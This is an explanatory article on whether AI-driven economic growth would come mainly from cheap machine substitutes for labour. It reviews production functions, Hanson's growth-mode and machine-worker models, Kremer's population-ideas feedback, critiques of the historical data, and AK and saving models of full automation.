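# Would AI-driven growth come mainly from cheap substitutes for labour? Automation in the economics of growth

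## What do growth models say about capital, labour and the labour share?

Growth economics studies why the output of whole economies rises over decades and who receives the income. Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, affects both. Machines have so far mostly worked alongside people. A bakery that buys a second oven, for example, gains little from it until it hires a second baker. Because the number of workers grows slowly, the supply of labour has limited how fast economies can grow.

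Artificial intelligence (AI) could remove that limit. If AI systems could do all the cognitive work that people do, would any speed-up in growth come mainly from cheap labour, which factories could produce at will, or from faster invention, since AI systems would also do research?

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economists' models of such a world. They conclude that fully automating the production of goods and services would by itself raise growth dramatically and push the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, towards zero. Automating only research, they find, would have more ambiguous effects.

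### Production functions and factor shares

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce from given inputs. The simplest version has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L:

Y = F(AK, BL)

Y is output. A and B stand for technology. A makes capital more effective and B makes labour more effective, so if B doubles, each worker does the work of two. Growth models usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier and longer guide to the same literature, defends this assumption by imagining a second Earth with the same workers and machines, which would presumably double world output.

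The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while other inputs stay fixed. In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, because a firm that paid less would lose its workers to a rival willing to pay more. Likewise, the rental price of a machine equals its marginal product. The labour share is the wage times the number of workers, divided by output. The remainder is the capital share, apart from any share that goes to land and natural resources. With constant returns, the payments to all inputs add up to output.

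The most common production function is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = (AK)^α × (BL)^(1−α)

Here the capital share always equals α and the labour share 1−α, however much capital the economy has. American data long fitted this well. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, reports that between 1948 and 2000 capital received on average 34.2% of income in the private business sector, and labour 65.8%. Economists therefore often set α at about one third.

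### The elasticity of substitution

Cobb-Douglas assumes that machines can replace people with a fixed degree of ease, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use σ% more machines per worker. The same measure applies to other pairs of inputs, such as two tasks in a production process, and its value for tasks may differ from its value for capital and labour.

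When σ is zero, inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, whatever they cost, as with two wheels for each bicycle frame. When σ is below one, the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful one can drive growth alone. When σ is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, which replace each other at a fixed rate, so their contributions add up.

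The elasticity also determines who gains as an input becomes abundant. Trammell and Korinek's 2020 guide illustrates this with consumer goods. People spent a larger part of their income on food when it was much scarcer, because it substitutes poorly for other things. They spent a larger part on factory goods as these became plentiful, because factory goods substitute easily for handmade ones. In the same way, a growing stock of machines lowers the capital share if σ is below one and raises it if σ is above one.

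The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers all these cases in one formula:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1−a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The weight a lies between zero and one. The exponent ρ is negative for gross complements and positive for gross substitutes. It equals one for perfect substitutes, and as ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas with α equal to a. The labour share is (1−a)(BL/Y)^ρ.

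Suppose four economies differ only in σ. Each starts with one unit of capital, one unit of labour, an output of one and a labour share of two thirds (a is one third, and A and B are both one). Capital then grows while labour and technology stay fixed.

| σ between capital and labour | ρ | Output with 2 units of capital | Output with 100 units of capital | Labour share with 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
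| 0.5 (gross complements) | −1 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 99.5% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 1.26 | 4.64 | 67% |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 0.5 | 1.30 | 16.0 | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 1.33 | 34.0 | 2% |

Output and the labour share differ little across the four cases when capital doubles, but they differ greatly when it increases a hundredfold. This is one reason economists can agree fairly well about the effects of a little more automation but disagree about the effects of a lot more.

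### Why capital alone has not sustained growth

In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow published the model that most later growth theory builds on. In it, people save a fixed fraction of output and invest it in new capital, while a fixed fraction of existing capital wears out each year. The key assumption is that capital has diminishing returns. With a capital exponent of one third, doubling capital alone raises output by about 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Output per unit of capital therefore falls by about 37%, and so does the marginal product of capital.

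Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce and technology saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If capital and output both start at 1, investment is 0.20 and wear is 0.05, so the capital stock grows by 15% in the first year. When capital reaches 8, output is only 2. Investment and wear are then both 0.40, so all saving goes into replacing old machines and growth stops. Doubling the saving rate to 40% would restart growth only until output reached about 2.8.

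Growth can continue if labour productivity rises. If B grows by 2% a year, the economy has in effect 2% more workers each year to operate new machines. Capital and output can then both grow by 2% a year indefinitely without the return on capital falling. Solow's model assumes this improvement in technology without explaining its causes.

American growth accounts are consistent with this. Jones calculates that output per hour in private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. Increases in capital relative to output contributed 0.1 percentage points of this, and changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as more schooling, contributed 0.3. The remaining 2.0 points, or 80%, came from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that more capital and labour do not explain. When firms add machines because technology has improved, Jones attributes the resulting growth to technology.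 Counting those machines separately would give capital a larger role.

If capital and labour are gross complements, the limit is stricter than in the Cobb-Douglas case. In the first row of the table, output can never exceed 1.5, however many machines the economy builds. Better machines do not raise this limit, since raising A has the same effect as adding capital. Trammell and Korinek infer in the 2020 guide that if AI only made capital more productive, it would not transform the economy, and the labour share would rise. To change the growth regime, AI has to make capital a closer substitute for labour.

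The same bottleneck may explain why past technology mostly raised the productivity of workers. Capital accumulates as output grows, but labour does not, so labour tends to be the scarce input. Inventions that make workers more productive therefore tend to be more profitable. Trammell and Korinek take this argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu. They put the growth of labour-augmenting technology in the developed world at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

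### The Kaldor facts

In the 1950s and 1960s, the economist Nicholas Kaldor described several regularities of industrial growth. The two that matter most for automation are that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run and that the labour share stays roughly constant. Jones and Romer (2010) reproduce his list, which also includes a stable return on capital and a stable ratio of capital to output.

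Growth in the United States has been remarkably steady. GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 after inflation, or about 2% a year. Jones finds that the rate differed only modestly between long periods, averaging 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Growth was not steady over a longer span, however. His combined figures for Western Europe and the United States show living standards roughly doubling between the year 1 and 1820, then rising more than twentyfold in the next two centuries. Growth has changed pace before, so the last 150 years are weak evidence that it cannot do so again.

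The claim that the labour share is constant has held up less well. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, find that the American labour share has declined since 1990, while Jones dates the marked decline from about 2000. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the share in the nonfarm business sector was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell to 52.8% in the following quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). This is a substantial fall, but the share is still far from zero, and machines that replace workers are only one of several possible causes.

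Replacing labour could undermine both regularities through the same mechanism. Most estimates suggest that capital and labour are gross complements, or at most a borderline case. The slower-growing input determines how fast output grows when the two are gross complements, but the faster-growing one does once they are gross substitutes. Capital can then keep accumulating without more workers or technology that makes workers more productive, because machines help to make more machines. In the limit, output becomes proportional to capital, as in an AK model. Output also grows faster than effective labour BL, so with a positive ρ the labour share given by the formula tends to zero.

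Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which growth is rapid but the labour share stays constant. In this economy, machines build machines without human help, but people and machines combine in Cobb-Douglas fashion to make consumer goods. The result requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one in consumer goods, so they set it aside.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

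"Faster growth" can mean several things. Under exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, as it roughly has been in rich countries. Under double-exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises so fast that output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens, for example, if the growth rate is proportional to output, so that each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before.

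The table shows three economies that start with output of 1 and growth of 2% a year. In the double-exponential economy, the growth rate rises by 2% a year (from 2% to 2.04%, and so on). In the hyperbolic economy, the growth rate is always 2% times output. Growth rates are in brackets and compound continuously.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
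| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 1.9 (3.3%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 3.4 (4.5%) | 5.0 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.6 (5.4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 595 (15%) | no value |

After 25 years the double-exponential and hyperbolic economies are almost indistinguishable, so a few decades of gently rising growth would not be enough to tell which path an economy was on. No real economy could follow either curve forever because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, basic physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. They treat the curves as describing growth only until land, energy or some other limit begins to constrain it.

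Explosive growth is a looser term for growth about ten times faster than today's, often defined as 30% a year or more. The term refers only to speed, so constant growth of 30% a year would be explosive but still exponential.

### Cognitive automation and full automation

The opening question supposed that AI could do all cognitive work. Trammell and Korinek similarly define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that would match or beat skilled people at every cognitive task, and they note that robotics is advancing more slowly. The strongest results about growth and the labour share concern full automation, in which machines can do every task in production, physical as well as cognitive, at some finite cost. An economy with AGI but poor robots would still need people to wire buildings and lay pipes, and it could not manufacture more of these workers as it could machines.

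*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the gap. It models the United States up to 2030, classes 62.4% of workers as cognitive, from managers to office staff, and lets AI affect only those workers' tasks. This group includes nurses and surgeons, so even this figure covers a good deal of manual work. The other 37.6% of workers, among them electricians and construction workers, keep their tasks throughout because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

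Partial automation can still have large effects in this model. In the most extreme of the three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, annual GDP growth reaches 15% and the labour share drops from 60% to 45%. The scenarios are illustrations, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

Cognitive automation could also speed up full automation, since designing better robots is largely cognitive work. Trammell and Korinek argue that even if automated research could not sustain rapid growth on its own, it could do so indirectly by shortening the time until machines can take over production as well.

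## Where does the idea of growth driven by cheap substitutes for labour come from?

Economists have worried for two centuries about machines that replace workers. In 1821 the British economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed machines benefited every class, but now argued they could reduce the demand for labour and leave workers worse off. Since then wages have mostly risen along with the use of machines, and most economists came to expect this to continue.

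Ricardo worried about the fate of workers. The idea that replacing them would also make the whole economy grow many times faster comes mostly from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson repeats a comparison between people and horses that computer scientists had often made. Carriages made horses more useful before cars replaced them, and computers might likewise make people more useful before replacing them.

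### Growth modes

Hanson begins his case with the long history of world output. For *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he took estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong and replaced the oldest ones with newer figures, which gave him 54 data points over two million years. DeLong had inferred early output from population, assuming that most people then lived close to subsistence.

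Three growth modes describe this series fairly well. A growth mode is a long period of roughly steady exponential growth, separated from the next by a quick change to a much faster rate. These are the figures from the version Hanson prefers:

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time of world output | Doublings of output in the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
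| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks odd because industry is much older than 2020 and world output has never doubled every six years. But in this version the world is still partway through a slow transition, so growth reflects a mixture of the old mode and the new one. Hanson also fitted a simpler version that adds up four exponential curves, in which the latest mode doubles every 15 years. In his more recent writing he uses round numbers for the doubling times: 250,000 years for foraging, 1,000 for farming and 15 for industry.

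To explain how a new mode of growth can take over so suddenly, Hanson imagines a small, fast-growing sector inside a large, slow one. At first the fast-growing sector is too small to affect total growth. Farming populations, for example, had been growing for several thousand years before they outnumbered foragers. Most fast-growing sectors slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them, but on rare occasions one changes the economy so much that the rest of it speeds up to match.

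In Hanson's preferred version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next jump were of similar size, world output would double about every two weeks. The simpler version gives a doubling time from about two and a half weeks to four years.

### Labour from factories

The history of growth modes doesn't show what would cause the next one. Hanson at first doubted that any single invention could. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that a technology could quickly bring very fast growth only if it greatly improved the worst investment that anyone still makes. To do so, it would have to make almost every kind of capital more productive. Nearly free electricity generation would not do this, for instance, because in his account most of what customers pay for is delivery. The gains from cheap computing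 would be slowed by the time it takes to train people who understand both computers and the work to be done.

A machine that could do almost any job comes much closer to passing this test, since nearly every investment needs labour. Hanson argues this in a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He writes that factories can usually double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows far more slowly. Since machines need workers, economies today have to grow mainly through innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the slow growth in the number of workers would no longer limit the economy. The economy would then behave like an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, and Hanson thinks it could plausibly double every month or so.

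Hanson doubts that the next growth mode would come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, though many people expect this. Feedback loops are common in an economy. Denser cities, for example, produce more innovation, which makes taller buildings and denser cities possible. Yet he counts only about five great accelerations in all of history, even when he includes the growth of animal brains and of genomes before humans existed. Almost all feedback loops therefore have modest effects, and being able to imagine one is little reason to expect an explosion. Labour from factories, by contrast, follows from standard growth theory, and its size and likely timing roughly fit the earlier pattern. Hanson also argues that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as clever as people, those machines would already have begun to replace workers.

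The argument from rarity is a good reason for caution about any particular feedback loop, including Hanson's. The argument about order is weaker. It depends on machines that can do research also being able to do most other work, but AI could automate research before robots could do plumbing well. The post also gives no data for how quickly factories can double capital. Even a factory that produces goods worth as much as itself within months relies on mines, power stations and suppliers that take longer to build.

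### A model with machine workers

The 2001 paper puts the idea into equations. Its simplest model has a Cobb-Douglas production function with three inputs:

Y = A × L^λ × K^κ × M^μ

Here A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, which assist workers, and K is all other capital, including people's skills. Labour, L, is the sum of human and machine workers, which are perfect substitutes. A machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer.

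Hanson assumes that population, general technology and computer prices change at fixed rates, even when growth speeds up. In his model, investors demand a constant rate of return, and new capital is ready for use at once and never wears out.

As long as computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. When computers become cheap enough for a machine worker to earn back its cost, investors start to build them. Wages then fall with the price of computers, although people who own capital can still become richer.

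The growth rate, g, follows from how quickly each input grows. For the return on capital to stay constant, K has to grow as fast as output. Computers grow faster than that, at g + d, where d is the rate at which their price falls, because the same spending buys more of them each year. Before machine workers arrive, labour grows only at the rate of population, n. If general technology improves at rate x, then:

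g = x + λn + κg + μ(g + d)

Solving for g gives:

g = (x + λn + μd) / (1 − κ − μ)

Once machine workers greatly outnumber people, labour grows at g + d too, and the solution becomes:

g = (x + (λ + μ)d) / (1 − κ − λ − μ)

The falling price of computers now has a much larger effect, because it is multiplied by λ + μ instead of μ alone. The denominator is also smaller, because the economy can produce labour, so extra output pays for extra workers, who produce more output.

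Hanson sets λ at 0.25, κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.02. Population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, so d is about 34.7%. Before machine workers, the formula gives growth of 2.07% divided by 0.48, or 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it gives 10.36% divided by 0.23, or 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows even faster, at about 80% a year.

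Hanson tries several variations. If customers still want people for some services, and a fifth of labour's original role stays with humans, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The main result holds if computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. The largest effect comes from letting technology improve with production experience. Automation that lowers the exponent on human labour only from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and with slightly more automation the model no longer has a steady growth rate. Hanson treats this version as an illustration and relies on the more cautious one.

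### What drives the jump from 4.3% to 45%

The model contains both cheap labour and technical progress, and the formula makes it possible to separate them. Suppose that machine workers are available but that computers stop getting cheaper, so d is zero. The growth rates are then:

| Computer prices | Before machine workers | After machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every two years | 4.3% | 45% |
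| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If computer prices stay constant, replacing human labour raises the growth rate by about half, which is a large increase by ordinary standards but far from explosive. In Hanson's main case, the falling price of computers accounts for about 41 percentage points of the 45% growth. Most of the increase therefore depends on a substitute for labour that keeps getting cheaper.

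Cheap machine workers do so little by themselves because Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together. The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling workers, computers and other capital would raise output by only about 71%. Hanson chose this over the usual constant returns to keep his estimates conservative and to allow a steady growth rate. With constant returns, the denominator in the second formula would be zero and no steady rate would exist. Building more machines could then sustain growth by itself, as in an AK model.

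In the blog post, growth is fast because factories can copy workers quickly and the copies do not run into diminishing returns. In the 2001 model, returns do diminish, but steadily cheaper computers make up for it. Either mechanism would be enough for very fast growth, but an economy with neither would grow at only 4.3%.

In Hanson's main case, the growth explosion depends on both cheap labour and invention. Computers become cheaper because engineers invent better chips and better ways to make them, but this invention does not speed up. Before machine workers, its benefits reach the economy through an input with an exponent of only 0.02. Afterwards, they reach it through inputs with a combined exponent of 0.27, more than thirteen times as large. Growth explodes because the existing rate of technical progress now applies to labour.

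### The projection for 2025

Hanson thought that growth of 45% a year might seem too strange to take seriously, so he pointed to historical trends. An early version of his work on growth modes gave a median date of around 2025 for a transition to a world economy that doubles every one to two years, though he called the uncertainty large. He also noted that cheap computers were expected to match the raw computing power of a human brain at about the same time.

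A doubling time of one to two years means growth of between 41% and 100% a year. The world economy grew by only a few per cent in 2025, a pace at which output takes about two decades to double. No transition to the faster rate was under way by the end of 2026.

A median date leaves an even chance that the event comes later, so passing it by a year is only mild evidence against the forecast. The spread of Hanson's dates is a bigger problem. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from June 1998, put the start of fast growth about a century and a half away. The revised paper on growth modes, from 2000, gives sample dates between 1976 and 2120 for the preferred version alone, depending on how one measures the length of a mode. Hanson acknowledges there that the method predicts timing less reliably than growth rates.

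The missed date is also little evidence for or against the 2001 model, which describes what would happen if machines could do most human work. Machines cannot yet do that, so nobody has been able to test the model's main prediction.

### More people, more ideas

Other economists see a smoother pattern in the same history. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, finds in DeLong's figures that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the world economy. In this view, farming and industry were parts of one long acceleration.

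The best-known explanation comes from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which combines two assumptions. The first is that technology limits population. When land is fixed, each additional person adds less food than the last, so a given level of technology can support only so many people. If land's share of output is one third, 1% better technology supports about 3% more people.

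Kremer's second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. A world with twice as many people then produces twice as many ideas, and everyone benefits from each one because using an idea doesn't use it up. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population. Because population keeps pace with technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

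The population estimates follow this pattern over most of history. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it had reached 2%. Across 37 periods, Kremer finds that each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster.

Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that cut off several populations from one another when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC. The model implies that larger areas, which began with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the regions' levels of technology followed the order of their land areas: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and, last, tiny Flinders Island, whose inhabitants had died out. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of all five falling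 in this order would be 1 in 120. However, five regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as Eurasia seeming to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

Taken literally, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended such a curve and announced, probably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has slowed sharply since peaking in 1968, because people had fewer children as they became richer. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by having population growth rise with income among the poor and fall with income among the rich.

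Total output has stayed closer to the old curve than population has. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BC that allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars. It lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy, but not necessarily in proportion. In his estimate, the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles. That is slower than in Kremer's simple model, but it still leads to infinite output at a finite date, with a median of 2047. Roodman does not expect this to happen. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model will eventually stop working, and that the economy may be less stable than steady growth makes it look.

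Falling birth rates may explain why growth stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes the earlier acceleration as a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when higher output in the leading economies began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI systems that could stand in for both workers and researchers would restore the loop, because an economy can spend its output on building more of them.

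Machine workers therefore remove a limit on production in both Hanson's account of history and that of Kremer's successors, who also treat them as new inventors.

### Few transitions and poor data

It is hard to tell whether growth has moved through distinct modes or accelerated continuously, because there are so few cases to study. Since humans appeared, the mode has changed only twice, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. To estimate the size of the next jump, Hanson adds a third case, the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, though he concedes that brain size is not obviously a form of economic output. Three cases, one of them of a different kind, give some reason to think another jump is possible but are hardly enough to establish its size.

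Neither account fits the last two centuries well. When Roodman fitted his model only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths the model generated. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. Three such results in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a real break with the past, as Hanson's account holds. But since 1990, growth has been slower than Roodman's model implies.

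Recent growth has also been slower than Hanson's preferred version implies. In that version, the old and new modes should have contributed equally in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Hanson's simpler version has done better. Using only data up to 1900, it projected that output would grow 35-fold in the following century, and the actual increase was 37-fold.

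The early data are a more basic weakness. For most of the period after 10,000 BC, both Kremer's series and Hanson's rely on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021) examined the atlas's sources and methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. The oldest source McEvedy and Jones cite for Burma is a count of houses in 1783, yet they give population figures back to 400 BC. They assume the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 for 35% of countries. They defend their world total for the year 1 partly because it fits the exponential curve they expected. Guinnane concludes that statistical results based on the atlas are unreliable.

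Kremer argues that errors of this kind should weaken the evidence for his theory, because random errors blur the link between population and growth, and filling gaps with exponential curves makes growth look steadier than it was. The second point has some force, though the figures it defends are still guesses. It also means that the atlas's figures may fit Hanson's steady modes better than they should.

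In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and finds very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before modern times. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long acceleration does.

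The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this criticism of the data in a reply to Garfinkel, but drew a different conclusion. He argued that without the early figures, the best remaining evidence is from after 1500, when growth sped up over several centuries. Three exponential curves fit that period badly, even though they have more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve. Davidson thinks one slow step up in growth could also fit the period.

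Replying in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman grants that growth may well have come in episodes and that all of them may be over, but he objects that nobody has a simple theory of why such episodes occur. He also points out that Hanson's version still leads to extreme forecasts, because if each mode is far shorter and faster than the last, growth over the sequence soon heads towards infinity.

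The reliable evidence thus covers about five centuries and one great acceleration in growth. That is too little to predict another acceleration, but Davidson notes that anyone who wants to rule one out would have to explain what caused the earlier ones and why that cause can no longer operate.

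## How fast would an economy grow if machines could replace every worker?

Economic growth has accelerated too few times for us to tell from history how fast a fully automated economy would grow. According to growth theory, though, the growth rate would depend mainly on how much of its output the economy invests and how quickly its machines can produce more machines.

### The AK model

The simplest case is perfect substitution between machines and workers:

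Y = AK + BL

Trammell and Korinek describe A in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5, a machine needs two years to produce output worth as much as itself.

Suppose people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year. Capital then changes by sY − dK a year. Replacing Y with AK + BL and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

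growth of capital = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term comes from human work, and it shrinks as machines accumulate faster than effective labour. Growth therefore settles at sA − d, and output becomes almost proportional to capital. Capital has no diminishing returns, unlike in Solow's model, because the machines also supply the labour.

If machines replaced every worker, the growth rate would still depend on A, the amount of output each unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose the economy invests 30% of its output and loses 10% of its capital to wear each year. If A is 0.5, growth settles at 5% a year, which several Asian economies have exceeded for decades with human workers. If A is 2, it settles at 50%. If A is below one third, investment cannot keep up with wear, and growth eventually stops.

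The labour share falls in both growing economies. If the number of workers and their productivity stay fixed, the share takes about 24 years to fall from 60% to 10% when A is 0.5, and less than three and a half years when A is 2.

Growth accelerates if A rises. If A starts at 0.5 and rises by 2% a year, the growth rate increases from 5% to 20% after 35 years and to 50% after 70. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on raising A once labour is no longer the scarce input.

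Capital accumulation can sustain growth even if machines are not perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek show that gross substitution, meaning an elasticity of substitution above one, is enough, because output per unit of capital then never falls below a floor. In the CES production function the floor is a^(1/ρ) × A, where a is the weight on capital, ρ is the substitution parameter and A is productivity. Growth settles at the saving rate s times the floor, minus the depreciation rate d.

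However, the floor on output per unit of capital can be low. In the first section's example, with σ = 2 between capital and labour, output per unit of capital starts at 1, drops to 0.16 with 100 units of capital and approaches one ninth as capital accumulates. An economy that invests 30% of output and loses 10% of its capital each year could then grow indefinitely only if its machines were more than three times as productive.

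### Would people keep saving enough?

When machines replace workers, income moves to the owners of capital. Today, people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital, so the shift could raise saving. But it could lower saving if most capital belongs to retired people who are spending their wealth.

Trammell and Korinek argue that saving is unlikely to fall far enough to cancel the acceleration, because fast-growing capital also pays a high return. In the standard model of saving, a person chooses a path on which consumption grows at this rate:

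(r − δ) / η

Here r is the return on investment, δ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. If A is 0.5 and a tenth of capital wears out each year, r is 40%. With δ at 2% and η at 2, people would choose growth of 19% a year, which would require investing 58% of output. If A keeps rising, the return rises too, and growth accelerates. People's saving choices could hold growth down permanently only if η rose without limit, so that rich people cared less and less about becoming richer.

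Some economists think something similar could happen. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes an economy in which most people cannot afford what the machines make, and the few who can afford it already have all they want. Firms would then cut production and investment. Imas also points to *Robots Are Us*, a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers saving so much that the capital stock shrinks.

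Trammell and Korinek's argument is about a single investor over time, so it doesn't rule out a fall in saving between generations. If old people spend everything they own before they die, the next generation's capital is limited to what young people save from their wages. Inheritance and competition would both weaken this effect. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, argues that companies and countries that own the machines would reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind rivals.

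### When expensive robots become worth building

The AK model starts with machines that can already replace workers at a reasonable price. Trammell and Korinek also consider robots that can do any job but cost too much to be worth building at first. Their model has a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which capital consists of ordinary equipment or robot workers:

Y = T × E^α × (L + M)^(1−α)

T is TFP, E is equipment, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of robots. Each robot does the work of one person and costs c.

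Before anyone builds a robot, an extra dollar of equipment raises output by αY/E. A dollar spent on robots would buy 1/c of a worker and raise output by (1−α)Y/(cL). Robots become the better investment once equipment per worker passes this level:

E/L = c × α/(1−α)

If α is one third, this happens when equipment per worker is worth half as much as a robot. Suppose each worker has $250,000 of equipment and this amount grows by 2% a year. Firms start to build robots after 35 years if a robot costs $1 million, and after about 150 years if it costs $10 million.

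This can happen even if robots never become cheaper, because wages rise as workers get more equipment and technology improves, until even a costly robot is cheaper than a person. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth and a falling labour share will probably come eventually, as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some finite cost.

The model gives little indication of when this would happen, though, and the change it describes is gradual. When firms build the first robots, a dollar spent on them earns exactly as much as a dollar spent on equipment, so growth does not jump. It speeds up over the following decades as TFP rises and robots do more of the work. An abrupt acceleration would require a sudden fall in the cost of robots.

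### Machines that build machines

In the economy mentioned in the first section, machines build machines unaided, while people and machines together make consumer goods. Capital grows at sA − d, where s is the share of the capital stock used to build more capital. If the production function for consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas with a capital exponent of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. Consumption then grows about 17% a year if capital grows 50%, and less than 2% if capital grows 5%.

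If people and machines are gross complements in making consumer goods, consumption eventually grows only as fast as workers become more productive, though the number of machines can still grow explosively. Such an economy would make vast quantities of steel and machine tools while haircuts and child care improved slowly, so its measured growth rate would depend heavily on how statisticians valued the machines.

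### Is the result a knife edge?

Critics object that growth in an AK model depends on capital having an exponent of exactly one. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the model notorious for this sensitivity. If the exponent is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually stop growth unless technology improves, and if it is slightly above one, output reaches infinity in finite time. There is no obvious reason why the exponent in a real economy should be exactly one.

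The objection is correct about the distant future of an economy with fixed technology. It matters less for how fast an economy with improving technology would grow. Trammell and Korinek show this by adding an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land:

Y = T × K^(1−f) × R^f

R is the fixed amount of land and natural resources, and f is their share of income. K includes the machines that have replaced workers, whose own contribution has become negligible. In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output. If that rate is g and TFP grows at rate x, then:

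g = x + (1−f)g

Solving for g gives x/f, or TFP growth divided by the share of inputs that cannot accumulate. With TFP growth of 1% a year, the formula gives:

| Share of inputs that cannot accumulate | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| 67% | 1.5% |
| 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |

The first row resembles a present-day economy with a constant workforce, in which labour is the main input that cannot accumulate. Full automation would move labour's share of income to machines, which can accumulate. Land and natural resources still could not, but Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these inputs below 5%. Even with an exponent of 0.95 instead of one, growth could therefore be more than ten times as fast as in the first row. Hanson's 2001 model, in which inputs that cannot accumulate have a 23% share, works in a similar way.

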